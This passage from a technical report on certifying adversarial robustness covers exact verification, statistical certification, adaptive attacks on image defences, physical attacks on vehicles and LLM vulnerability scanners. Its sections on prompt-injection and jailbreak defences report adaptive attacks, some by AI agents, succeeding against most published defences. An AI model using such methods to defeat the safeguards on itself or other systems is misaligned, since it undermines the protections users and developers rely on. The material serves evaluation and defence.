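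These averages also leave out hard cases, because Marro and Lombardi excluded the examples for which the solver failed to prove a minimum, about 12% of the digit examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Their networks were also weak classifiers, and the best one for CIFAR-10 labelled only 56% of ordinary images correctly. Marro and Lombardi warn that the results may not hold for other data or defences. None of the networks had the noisy or missing gradients that caused the worst failures in Pintor and colleagues' tests.

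Because the overestimates were so regular, Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for them with a linear formula. The corrected distance may be a better estimate, but it is no longer a bound, since it can be smaller than the true minimum. *Certified Training* (2022) reports a similar trade-off. On 100 images, its method usually estimated the worst-case loss more accurately than PGD, but its estimates gave no guarantee because they were often below the true worst case. A certifier can use a corrected figure to judge how much the attack probably missed, but should not report it as a measured result.

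Marro and Lombardi published their models and all the adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. A laboratory can run its own toolkit on those models and compare the distances it finds with the exact ones, without running a solver. This would catch many coding errors and bad defaults before the laboratory uses the toolkit on a customer's system.

### What the solver does and how far it scales

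Tjeng and colleagues translate the network into a set of linear constraints, with some variables that can only be 0 or 1. They do this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Before solving, they compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each unit's input x, over all the images within ε of the original. If l is at least zero, the unit always passes on its input. If u is at most zero, it always outputs zero. Only the undecided units need a 0-or-1 variable a, and their output y has to satisfy

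$$y \le x - l(1-a),\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \ge 0$$

Setting a to 1 forces y = x, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, though the solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε is NP-complete, and computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient general solution.

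Solving time depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same 4,804 units. The network trained with a method that makes proofs easier had about 121 undecided units per image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. The network trained with PGD examples had about 546, and the solver took 136 seconds.

Their largest network had 107,496 units, and the solver exceeded its limit of 20 minutes per image on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 images. But this network, which also came from the proof-friendly training, classified only 27% of ordinary images correctly. Marro and Lombardi's networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and their experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million parameters. For most products, then, exact solving is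 suited to validating the attack tool on a small model rather than testing the product itself.

### Bracketing robust accuracy

A solver that runs out of time is still useful, because it may have settled most of the images. Its proofs and the attack's successes bound the true robust accuracy from below and above, respectively.

The same approach works for the smallest successful change to one image. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), PGD finds an upper bound on that change, adjusting ε much as *AttackBench* does. A linear program finds a lower bound, doubling ε after it proves the image safe and halving it otherwise. The tightest version of the program took so much computation that the experiment covered only ten images per dataset.

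The table converts some of Tjeng and colleagues' results to robust accuracy, in per cent. The first four rows are for networks that classify handwritten digits, and the last is for the large CIFAR-10 network. The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Network and training | ε | No attack | PGD | Solver, at most | Solver, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, proof-friendly | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 95.62 |
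| Small convolutional, PGD examples | 0.1 | 99.04 | 95.90 | 95.79 | 92.79 |
| One hidden layer, proof-friendly | 0.1 | 95.82 | 88.49 | 85.64 | 69.19 |
| Small convolutional, proof-friendly | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 51.02 |
| Large residual, proof-friendly | 8/255 | 27.07 | 23.48 | 22.71 | 22.40 |

With a pass mark of 55%, the network in the fourth row would pass a PGD test at 60.78%, although its true robust accuracy is 51.02%. PGD missed adversarial examples that the solver found for nearly 10% of the images, which can happen without any of the usual faults.

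The second row shows how a certifier can decide without an exact value. A pass mark of 90% lies below the bracket, so the network provably passes. A mark of 97% lies above it, so the network fails. A mark of 94% lies inside it, so the certifier needs more solving time or a stronger attack to decide.

The bracket in the third row is wide because the solver ran out of time on many images, so its width isn't evidence that the model is weak. A different verifier proved 372 of those images safe. Proofs from different tools can be combined input by input, just as successful attacks can, so if the test set had the usual 10,000 images, these proofs raise the lower limit from 69.19% to 72.91%.

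Faster verifiers use approximations and can greatly underestimate robustness. On networks not trained for these verifiers, the best approximate ℓ∞ bound was less than half the true minimum distance to an adversarial example. A network that is robust up to ε = 0.1 might therefore be proven robust only up to 0.05.

Some tools also report "lower bounds" that are only estimates. ART includes CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image and uses statistics to estimate how close the nearest adversarial example could be. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) compared CLEVER with attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Under the ℓ2 norm, with CLEVER's most thorough settings, the estimated lower bound was larger than the distance to a known adversarial example for 14% to 17% of the images, depending on the model.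 With the fastest settings, tested on two models, this happened for 36% to 37% of the images. The thorough settings took between 19 and 32 hours per model.

Siedel and colleagues note that CLEVER gives no guarantee, so a certifier who sees "robustness lower bound" in a toolkit's report should check whether the bound was proved or estimated. Upper bounds also need care. Siedel and colleagues found that ART's PGD variants and its AutoAttack use the whole budget instead of stopping when the label changes. This does no harm in a test at a fixed ε, but it makes the distances these attacks return a poor measure of the smallest successful change.

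### From planted weaknesses to a corrected rate

A certifier who knows how many weaknesses a tool misses might correct for them. Suppose a tool finds 80 of 100 planted weaknesses, a sensitivity of 80%, and then flags 10% of the target system's inputs as vulnerable. If the tool also finds 80% of the target's vulnerable inputs, the true share is 10% / 0.8, or 12.5%.

Chance makes this figure imprecise. With 80 successes out of 100, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, which puts the true share between about 11.5% and 14%. The calculation also assumes that every reported success is real, but a language model used as a judge may count some harmless answers as successes.

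The bigger problem is that the 80% may not apply to the target. If the tool finds only 40% of the target's vulnerable inputs, the true share is 25%. If a component of the target removes the gradients the tool needs, the sensitivity could be close to zero, and no correction would help.

Tjeng and colleagues' exact results can be used to test this assumption. They examined the small convolutional network at four values of ε, using a separate version trained for each, with the same architecture and type of training. Excluding images that the model misclassified without an attack, PGD broke 89% of the images that the solver could break at ε = 0.1, 82% at 0.2, 79% at 0.3 and 57% at 0.4.

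PGD broke 13.1% of all the test images at ε = 0.4. A certifier who divided this by 0.89, the sensitivity measured at ε = 0.1, would have estimated the vulnerable share at 14.7%, well below the true share of 22.9%.

Planted weaknesses also differ from real ones because the person who plants them decides how hard they are to find. The binarization test puts its example at the edge of the budget in a two-class problem, whereas the real model may have a thousand classes and adversarial examples in many directions. But the test keeps most of the target model, including any layers that spoil the gradients, so it is a better guide than weaknesses planted in an unrelated reference model.

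If a tool finds few of the weaknesses planted in a target, that is a good reason to reject it for that target. Even when it finds most of them, a figure corrected for its sensitivity is only a rough estimate and should be reported as a range, alongside the uncorrected result.

### How many inputs to test

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty, because the test covers only a sample of the inputs the system will receive. Suppose an attack fails on all 300 inputs in a random sample. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The certifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds on at most about 1% of such inputs. In general, if an attack fails on all n inputs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs.

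The limit applies only to this attack with these settings, and a stronger attack could succeed more often. A faulty program that returned every image unchanged would also have no successes on 300 correctly classified images, and the calculation would give the same 1% limit. Testing more inputs makes the estimate of the attack's success rate more precise but doesn't make the attack stronger.

Sampling error can be much smaller than the error from a weak attack. At ε = 0.4, PGD gave a figure of 60.78% on 10,000 images. The sampling error of that figure is about one percentage point either way, but the attack's weakness accounted for almost ten points. A confidence interval alone would leave out most of the uncertainty in such a result.

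The inputs also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 inputs are ten slight variations of each of 30 images, and the variations of an image always succeed or fail together. The sample then contains only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

### PROSAC

An attacker can also choose the attack's settings, such as the step size and the number of steps. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a sampling limit with a search for the most damaging settings to give a statistical guarantee about one attack. Although its full name includes "provably safe certification", the method does not prove that no attack works or provide an authority's decision.

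The tester fixes the model, the attack, the norm and ε. For a given setting λ of the attack, the adversarial risk is the probability that the model classifies a random input correctly and the attack then causes it to misclassify that input. The maximum risk R* is the highest adversarial risk among a fixed list of settings. Feng and colleagues call a model (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that has at most a probability ζ of passing a model whose R* is above α. They set α to 10% and ζ to 5%.

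The test starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, meaning that R* is above α, and looks for enough evidence to reject it. For each setting, it measures the share R̂ of n sample inputs on which the attack succeeds and computes a p-value, which is small if so few successes would be unlikely for an unsafe model:

$$p(\lambda) = \min\Big\{ e^{-n\,h(\hat R,\,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le \lceil n\hat R\rceil\big) \Big\}$$

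$$h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The first term shrinks as R̂ falls further below α. The second is e (about 2.72) times the probability of seeing so few successes in n tries if the true rate were exactly α. Both are valid bounds, so the test uses the smaller one. It then takes the largest p-value over all the settings and passes the model only if that value is at most ζ. The evidence therefore has to be strong enough for every setting, so the model can't pass because of a single lucky one.

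With 1,000 images, the cut-off is around 80 successes under the worst setting. If there are 75 successes, the p-value is about 0.01 and the model passes. If there are 85, the p-value is about 0.17 and the model fails, even though the observed rate of 8.5% is below the limit of 10%.

Trying every setting on 1,000 images would take too long for a large model, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the p-value depends on the settings and tries those that look most likely to raise it. Because this search only approximates the largest p-value, the formal guarantee requires a stricter threshold than ζ. This threshold approaches ζ as the search gets longer.

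They compared the search with a full grid of 100 settings for one black-box attack on ResNet-18. After enough rounds, the search gave a higher p-value than the grid, which is a conservative error. This is odd because their algorithm returns the average of the p-values it has seen, which should not exceed the largest value on the grid. Random variation between runs of the attack may explain the result, but a test of one attack on one model is weak evidence that the search is reliable.

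The main experiment applied PROSAC to nine ImageNet models, using 1,000 images and several white-box and black-box attacks. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, did better than ResNets, and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type. Adversarially trained models generally did better too, but their ordinary accuracy was considerably lower. White-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, even with smaller budgets.

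For a certifier, the guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the chosen attack and the listed settings. Feng and colleagues ran their attacks from a public library, and a bug there would lower the measured risk under every setting.
- It controls the chance of passing an unsafe model but not the chance of failing a safe one. They accept that the method may be too cautious.
- The risk leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. A model that misclassifies 95% of its inputs can't have a risk above 5%, so it counts as safe at α = 10%. The certificate needs a separate minimum for ordinary accuracy.
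- The 5% describes how often the procedure would pass an unsafe model. It isn't the probability that a particular model that passed is unsafe, although they loosely describe it that way.

The statistical part doesn't depend on the choice of attack. A certifier could run a whole suite of attacks and count an input as broken if any of them breaks it. Each input would still give one yes-or-no result, so the same formula would apply. The guarantee would then cover an attacker who can use every attack in the suite.

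## Defences and deployed systems that standard attacks do not fit

Running a suite of attacks gives assurance only against an attacker limited to that suite. A real attacker can study the defence and design an adaptive attack for it. Even a bug-free standard attack can be the wrong test, because it relies on assumptions about the model that a defence may break. Toolkits also change the digital input to a single model, whereas a certificate usually covers a product with sensors, several models and a range of operating conditions.

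### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attackers, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven appeared strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design gave gradient attacks no useful direction to follow. New attacks reduced accuracy to zero on four of the seven, to 5% and 9% on two others, and to 55% on the last. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy, though under different perturbation budgets.

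Besides shattered and stochastic gradients, the paper identified vanishing and exploding ones. They arise when a defence passes the image through the same computation many times, because the gradient is then a product with one factor for each pass. After 100 passes, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to about two ten-billionths of its original size, and 1.2 makes it about 80 million times larger. An attack can avoid this by searching only among images that the repeated passes leave unchanged, because it can then skip those passes when it computes the gradient.

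*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way by their developers. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to target the new one.

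Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't use the result to estimate how often defences fail in general. It is still hard to dismiss, because the developers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group didn't reply.

### One defence from 50% to 0.16%

One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Its developers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version combined with adversarial training, but they had used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

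Tramèr and colleagues first ran Foolbox's PGD for 400 steps at ε = 8/255. The loss jumped up and down throughout the run, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. To see why, they changed an image by up to 0.1% in a random direction and plotted the model's logits. The logits stayed almost constant between sudden jumps to new levels. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are the largest, which switches parts of the network on and off.

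PGD assumes that the gradient of the loss at the current image roughly predicts how the loss will change over the next step. On this network, the gradient describes only the plateau that the image is on, and a step of ordinary size crosses many plateaus. For example, brightening a pixel one level at a time might move the loss from 2.0 to 2.4, 2.1, 2.7, 2.5 and then 3.0. Brightening the pixel raises the loss overall, but the gradient at any single point could be zero or point the other way.

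The adaptive attack estimates the slope of the loss over a wider area. At each step, it draws 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to ε, and uses them to estimate which way the loss tends to rise. After 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. For a version of the defence without adversarial training, it fell from a claimed 13.1% to zero.

This attack evaluates the model about two million times per image, a thousand times the limit in *AttackBench*. A laboratory with a similar limit could not have run it. With a pass mark of 45%, the developers' figure of 50.0% would have been enough to certify a model with almost no robustness.

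The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't use k-winners-take-all, kept 46% accuracy under their own attacks. It also differs in other ways from the network that does, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that k-winners-take-all made adversarial training worse. A model learns to resist only the adversarial examples it is trained on, and a weak training attack doesn't reliably find them.

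The developers had also tested transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't normally disprove a claim of 50% or less accuracy under attack. Certifiers without access to a product's internals often have to rely on transfer attacks, and they should not treat a pass as confirming such a claim.

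### An attack with the wrong objective

The optimisation can also work perfectly but have the wrong objective. A detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the logits change suspiciously. Its developers claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at ε = 8/255.

PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest successful change, which leaves its images so close to the boundary between two classes that noise often changes the predicted label. The detector can recognise both attacks because ordinary images show neither pattern.

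Tramèr and colleagues changed PGD's objective to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to zero, below the rate at which the detector rejects harmless images.

The developers had combined PGD with EoT, the standard remedy for random defences, but had kept PGD's original objective. Running the attack for longer would not have helped, because PGD's loss rewards the kind of overconfidence that the detector flags. A certifier who sees "adaptive attack" in a developer's report should therefore check what objective the attack used, as well as whether it handled randomness.

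### Newer image defences

Many recent defences try to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. Diffusion purifiers do this by adding noise and then removing it in many steps with an image-generating network. These purifiers also cause problems for the standard repairs to attacks.

BPDA computes the gradient as if the defence's filter did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression, which change images little. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximate gradient does not match what the defence does. The tester needs the exact gradient through every purification step, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) identifies memory limits and randomness as the main obstacles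 to computing it.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. It therefore uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 random samples per step, or 4,000 gradient samples per image. It also runs AutoAttack with full gradients for a fair comparison with adversarially trained models. Using both attacks is sensible for a certifier too, provided the report gives the two scores separately.

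The DiffBreak attack, which makes smooth, broad changes to an image instead of fine-grained ones, causes an even larger drop. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%. DiffBreak doesn't limit its changes with an ordinary norm, so this result doesn't refute a claim about ℓ∞ changes of at most 8/255, but it does show that the claim covers less than a buyer might think. TARO's own purifier did substantially better, though DiffBreak was developed in response to earlier purifiers. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises another group for testing an improved defence only with the attack that had broken its predecessor.

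Old defences keep returning in new products. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two of them, JPEG compression and adding noise, as protection for AI agents that view online shop pages. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with noise. An adaptive attack reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the figures are imprecise, but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty.

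A developer may also respond to a successful attack by changing the defence. After the two rounds of bugs in Sabre described earlier, its developers released two more versions. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* broke the first of these by disabling one line of code during the attack, which returned robust accuracy to zero. Adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings broke the next version. Both changes to the attack were trivial once found, but the previous attack, run unchanged, would have given each new version a good score.

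Standard attacks sometimes work on unusual models. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested random ensembles, which choose between several networks each time they classify an image. It found that PGD without EoT worked very well when the networks had ordinary training and the same architecture, and that one adversarial example could fool all of them. Plain PGD did badly on an ensemble of more diverse models, but AutoAttack still worked.

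Standard attack settings can also be unreliable for testing conventional models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. On one version of ResNet-20, a standard architecture, a gradient attack allowed to change every pixel completely still left robust accuracy at 16%, when it should have been zero. The researchers had to refine APGD before they could test the model properly.

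A certifier can't tell from a description of the architecture alone whether an attack fits. A quick plot of the loss around a few images may help. For one randomised defence, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a loss surface so spiky that ordinary gradient descent was unlikely to work. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother, which suggested that the randomness caused much of the spikiness.

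### Defences for language models

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually using fixed lists of old prompts or weak automated attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones.

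The failed assumption was that an attacker would keep using prompts the defence already blocks. Testing with a list of old prompts can show that a defence stops those prompts, and may help catch regressions, but it can't show how well the defence works against someone who rewrites them.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario, including ones in which the fixed attacks had always failed. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring system. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple algorithms find adversarial examples far better than people do.

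They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, to find out whether a defence could be beaten at all. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, choosing the most promising attack for each defence. The 90% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed, and it can't be used to rank the defences.

Some newer defences have resisted attacks better. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically generates prompt injections and adapts them to the defence. It tested ten defences for AI agents on five models and found that fixed benchmarks often greatly overstated the protection. On an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the fixed attack's success rate near its minimum, but AutoDojo raised the rate against all of them except Progent. The defences that resisted attacks tended to restrict the system around the model instead of relying on the model to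 spot a malicious instruction.

An adaptive tool can become outdated too. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence for agents, tried AutoDojo on the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it added little to the original attacks. The paper rightly left those results out of its stress tests because the attack put so little pressure on the defence. When an attack also fails without the defence, its low success rate does not show whether the defence works. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models.

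The threat model should also include the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

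Newer models show the same pattern. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 3.1% with a single attempt, so if the limit were 5%, it would pass a test with one attempt and fail a test with 15.

### A traffic sign on a real road

Suppose a certifier wants to know whether a car's camera system can withstand an attack on a stop sign. The toolkit takes a photograph of the sign and runs PGD, which can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, independently of its neighbours.

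An attacker at the roadside can't do this. Part of the photograph is sky and trees, which the attacker can't repaint. The sign may be 20 pixels wide when the car is far away and 100 when it is close, so a pattern designed for the pixels in one frame will fall on different pixels in the next. Sunlight and the camera can also change the brightness by more than 8 levels.

But the attacker can stick black tape on the sign. If the tape darkens the pixels it covers from 200 to 30, each changes by 170 levels, more than 20 times the budget. An ℓ∞ test with ε = 8/255 will never include such an image, however long it runs. Raising ε to 170/255 wouldn't help, because the attack could then turn the whole photograph grey, and every classifier would fail.

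A limit on the number of changed pixels, the ℓ0 norm, describes tape more closely. Tape that covers a tenth of a 100 × 100 pixel image changes 1,000 pixels. But a standard ℓ0 attack could scatter those changes anywhere, including the sky, and choose different pixels for each frame. A toolkit may also offer an attack that pastes a patch onto the image. This is a better match for tape, but the tester still has to account for distance, viewing angle and light.

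*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) lists published attacks on the AI components of vehicles. The table compares some of them with the standard test.

| Change | Could someone do it on the road? | Does an ℓ∞ test at ε = 8/255 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A different small change to every pixel | No | Yes |
| Graffiti or tape on a sign | Yes | No |
| A sign with an altered shape | Yes | No |
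| Lines added to the road surface | Yes | No |
| An object that hides another from a LiDAR sensor | Yes | No, since LiDAR measures distances with laser light |

These attacks may be physically possible and still fail against a complete car. Of the five deliberate attacks in the list, only one had been tried on a vehicle or a similar testbed. The real incidents that Fernández Llorca and colleagues found were probably ordinary failures, not attacks. They point out that this lack of real cases makes it hard to write a realistic threat model, and that researchers haven't agreed on which norm to use for autonomous vehicles.

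In their December 2023 count of attack libraries, only ART and SecML supported data other than images. ART had 41 attacks that alter a model's input, Foolbox had 17, SecML and AdvBox had 10 each, and CleverHans had 6. The counts for ART and Foolbox are well below those that Catal and Günther published six months later, probably because the two groups counted differently. A certifier can't use the size of a library to judge whether it covers a LiDAR system, for which few attack implementations exist.

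### Several components and one certificate

A failure in one component may not cause the whole car to fail. Suppose tape on a stop sign makes the sign reader wrong in 40% of single frames, and the car acts on a reading only if three frames in a row agree. If the errors were independent, all three frames would be wrong only 6.4% of the time. But the same tape appears in every frame, so the errors tend to occur together, and all three frames could be wrong close to 40% of the time.

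If the car also has a digital map that lists the stop sign, it might stop anyway. Testing the sign reader alone with a toolkit would then overstate the danger. In another design, an error too small to count as a failure in one model might cause the next model to produce a wrong output.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe two ways to test such systems. The tester can examine each model separately and then test larger and larger combinations, or attack the complete system and investigate the parts only when it fails. They warn that there is little research on either approach, and that testing the parts alone doesn't reliably assess the whole system.

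Attacking the complete system first seems better for a certificate, since this measures the failures that matter to users. It is also harder, because gradients may not pass from one component to the next and a failed attack reveals little about which part stopped it. Results for each component can help explain why an attack failed, but the certificate should list which parts of the product the attack included.

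The tester should still have full access to the models, even if a real attacker wouldn't. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend giving an independent auditor confidential access so that the audit can cover a worst-case attacker. Knowing the model's parameters makes the search for attacks more powerful, and the tester can use them without assuming that an attacker could change individual pixels inside the car.

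### Is adaptive testing practical for certifiers?

Adaptive testing finds more weaknesses but is hard to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. If they are right, the result depends on who does the testing. Nasr and colleagues concede that human attackers vary in skill and that testing with many of them is expensive.

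This can be unfair. Suppose two companies submit equally weak products. One gets an expert who finds the flaw in a week, and the other gets someone who never finds it. The first company can't reasonably dispute its failure, because anyone can check the adversarial examples, but its competitor has a certificate it shouldn't have. A fixed suite of attacks would at least have treated both products alike, even if it passed them both.

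The usual approach is to treat a standard suite as the minimum and follow it with expert testing. The suite quickly rules out the weakest systems and gives a score that others can reproduce. The expert can then concentrate on whatever the suite doesn't fit, such as a randomised filter or a detector. Using both is more convincing than using either alone, provided that surviving the suite never counts as a pass by itself.

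Certifiers can reduce the differences between experts by fixing each expert's time, computing power and access. They can also ask for a record of failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually present only the final successful attack, which teaches readers little about how to find one. Failed attacks matter even more to a certifier, because when a system passes, they are the only evidence of how hard the experts tried to break it.

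Keeping some tests secret is more controversial. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend it because developers may tune their models to a known audit, especially when libraries contain so few attacks. Ordinary vehicle testing has a similar problem, since a car could learn to recognise the standard dummies on a test track but not pedestrians in different clothes. But outsiders can't check a secret test for bugs. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threat model and the standard attacks in advance, then disclose the secret attack to the developer after the decision.

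### Automating the expert

It now looks possible to automate some adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defences by writing their own attack code. It contains 24 exercise-style defences from a teaching course, which have clean, simple code, and 51 implementations from research projects.

The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The gap was about as wide for Claude Opus 4 alone and wider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

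| Model | Exercise-style defences broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |

The two models performed almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A certifier who compared automated attackers only on the exercises would have missed this difference. These results come from models available in 2025, so current ones may well do better.

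An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports where agents got stuck. Each agent had to get the model to classify an image, compute a usable gradient, make a one-step attack work and then extend it to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had the defence running in the required form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow.

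These failures are not evidence of robustness. If an automated attacker fails on a product, the certifier needs to know whether it ran a working attack or never got past an outdated software package. The benchmark is also too lenient on defences to be used for certification. It counts a defence as broken only if accuracy falls below half of its original value, so a model that dropped from 90% to 50% would count as unbroken, even though it would fail a pass mark of 55%.

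The agents' attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a certifier could run many of them before paying for an expert. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the agents might have seen during training, but giving the agents the relevant attack paper barely improved their results.

*Claudini* (2026) provides newer evidence from language models. Its agents had a library of existing attacks, the earlier results and a program that scored each new attempt under a fixed computing budget. They designed algorithms that significantly outperformed more than 30 existing methods, including versions with automatically tuned settings. The improvement carried over to targets the agents hadn't seen.

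Without the library, the agents did significantly worse. Much of their strength seems to come from improving and combining published ideas. That makes them good candidates for testing between a fixed suite and a human expert, a stage where many defences fail to some variation on a known attack. They give less reassurance about a defence that can only be broken with a new idea. Errors in a public library could also mislead the agents, just as they mislead human testers.

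## Language-model scanners and the judges that score them

A language model's response, unlike an image classifier's, has no label that shows whether an attack worked. A scanner therefore needs a judge, which is a rule, model or person that decides whether the attack succeeded. A classifier's robust accuracy under attack can only be too high, but a scanner's attack success rate (ASR) can be too high or too low, because the judge may count harmless answers or miss harmful ones. The ASR can't serve as an upper or lower bound unless someone has checked the judge.

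### From prompt to report

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tried out four scanners and found the same design in all of them:

1. An attacker supplies a prompt. A static attacker takes it from a stored list, while an attacker model writes it during the test.
2. The scanner sends the prompt to the target model and records the response, often several times because the answers vary.
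3. A judge labels each response.
4. The scanner adds up the labels, usually into an ASR for each type of attack.
5. A report presents these rates, ideally with the prompts, responses and labels behind them.

In garak, a "probe" supplies the prompts for one kind of weakness and a "detector" is the judge. An optional "buff" alters the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. Most probes use a fixed list of prompts, but one uses a model trained on earlier successful attacks to hold a conversation with the target. Garak's report can group results by several published lists of risks, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings give different top-level results. A certifier should therefore ask for the results of each probe.

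The other three scanners in the comparison implement the design differently. PyRIT's attacker model can hold a long conversation with the target, and after each reply the judge decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. An error by this judge affects the attack as well as the score, because a false alarm can end the conversation before the attacker has achieved anything. Giskard, from a company of the same name, uses a model to turn a description of the product into safety requirements, then uses these to write attacks and judge the answers. Meta's CyberSecEval tests models that write code. One of its tests gives the model the ten lines before a known insecure passage and checks whether the model's continuation is insecure.

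### String matching and model judges

The simplest judge searches the response for particular words. Anyone can read the rule, and it gives the same verdict every time. It works well when attack success can be defined exactly. For example, one garak probe asks for code and then checks whether the recommended software packages exist in a public index, since an attacker could register the name of one that doesn't. A lookup is a better judge of this than a language model would be.

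String matching works poorly when meaning depends on context. Brokman and colleagues describe a Giskard rule that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. The word appeared in a statement that the target was willing to produce unethical content, so the rule recorded a successful attack as a failure. A garak rule missed another successful attack because it required a colon after a name and the response had none.

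A language-model judge can follow context, but it can also misread its instructions. In one conversation, the attacker asked for two answers, one ordinary and one without restrictions. The target refused in the first and complied in the second. The judge recognised the harmful content but labelled the whole response safe because it contained a refusal. Giskard's judge made the opposite mistake, marking a target's refusal to help with hacking as a failure. Giskard had generated a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, even though the product's description ruled this out, and the judge failed the refusal for not offering one.

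PyRIT and Giskard prompt their judges to explain each verdict, which helps a reviewer find such mistakes. But the same model generates the explanation, so it may not show how the model reached its verdict.

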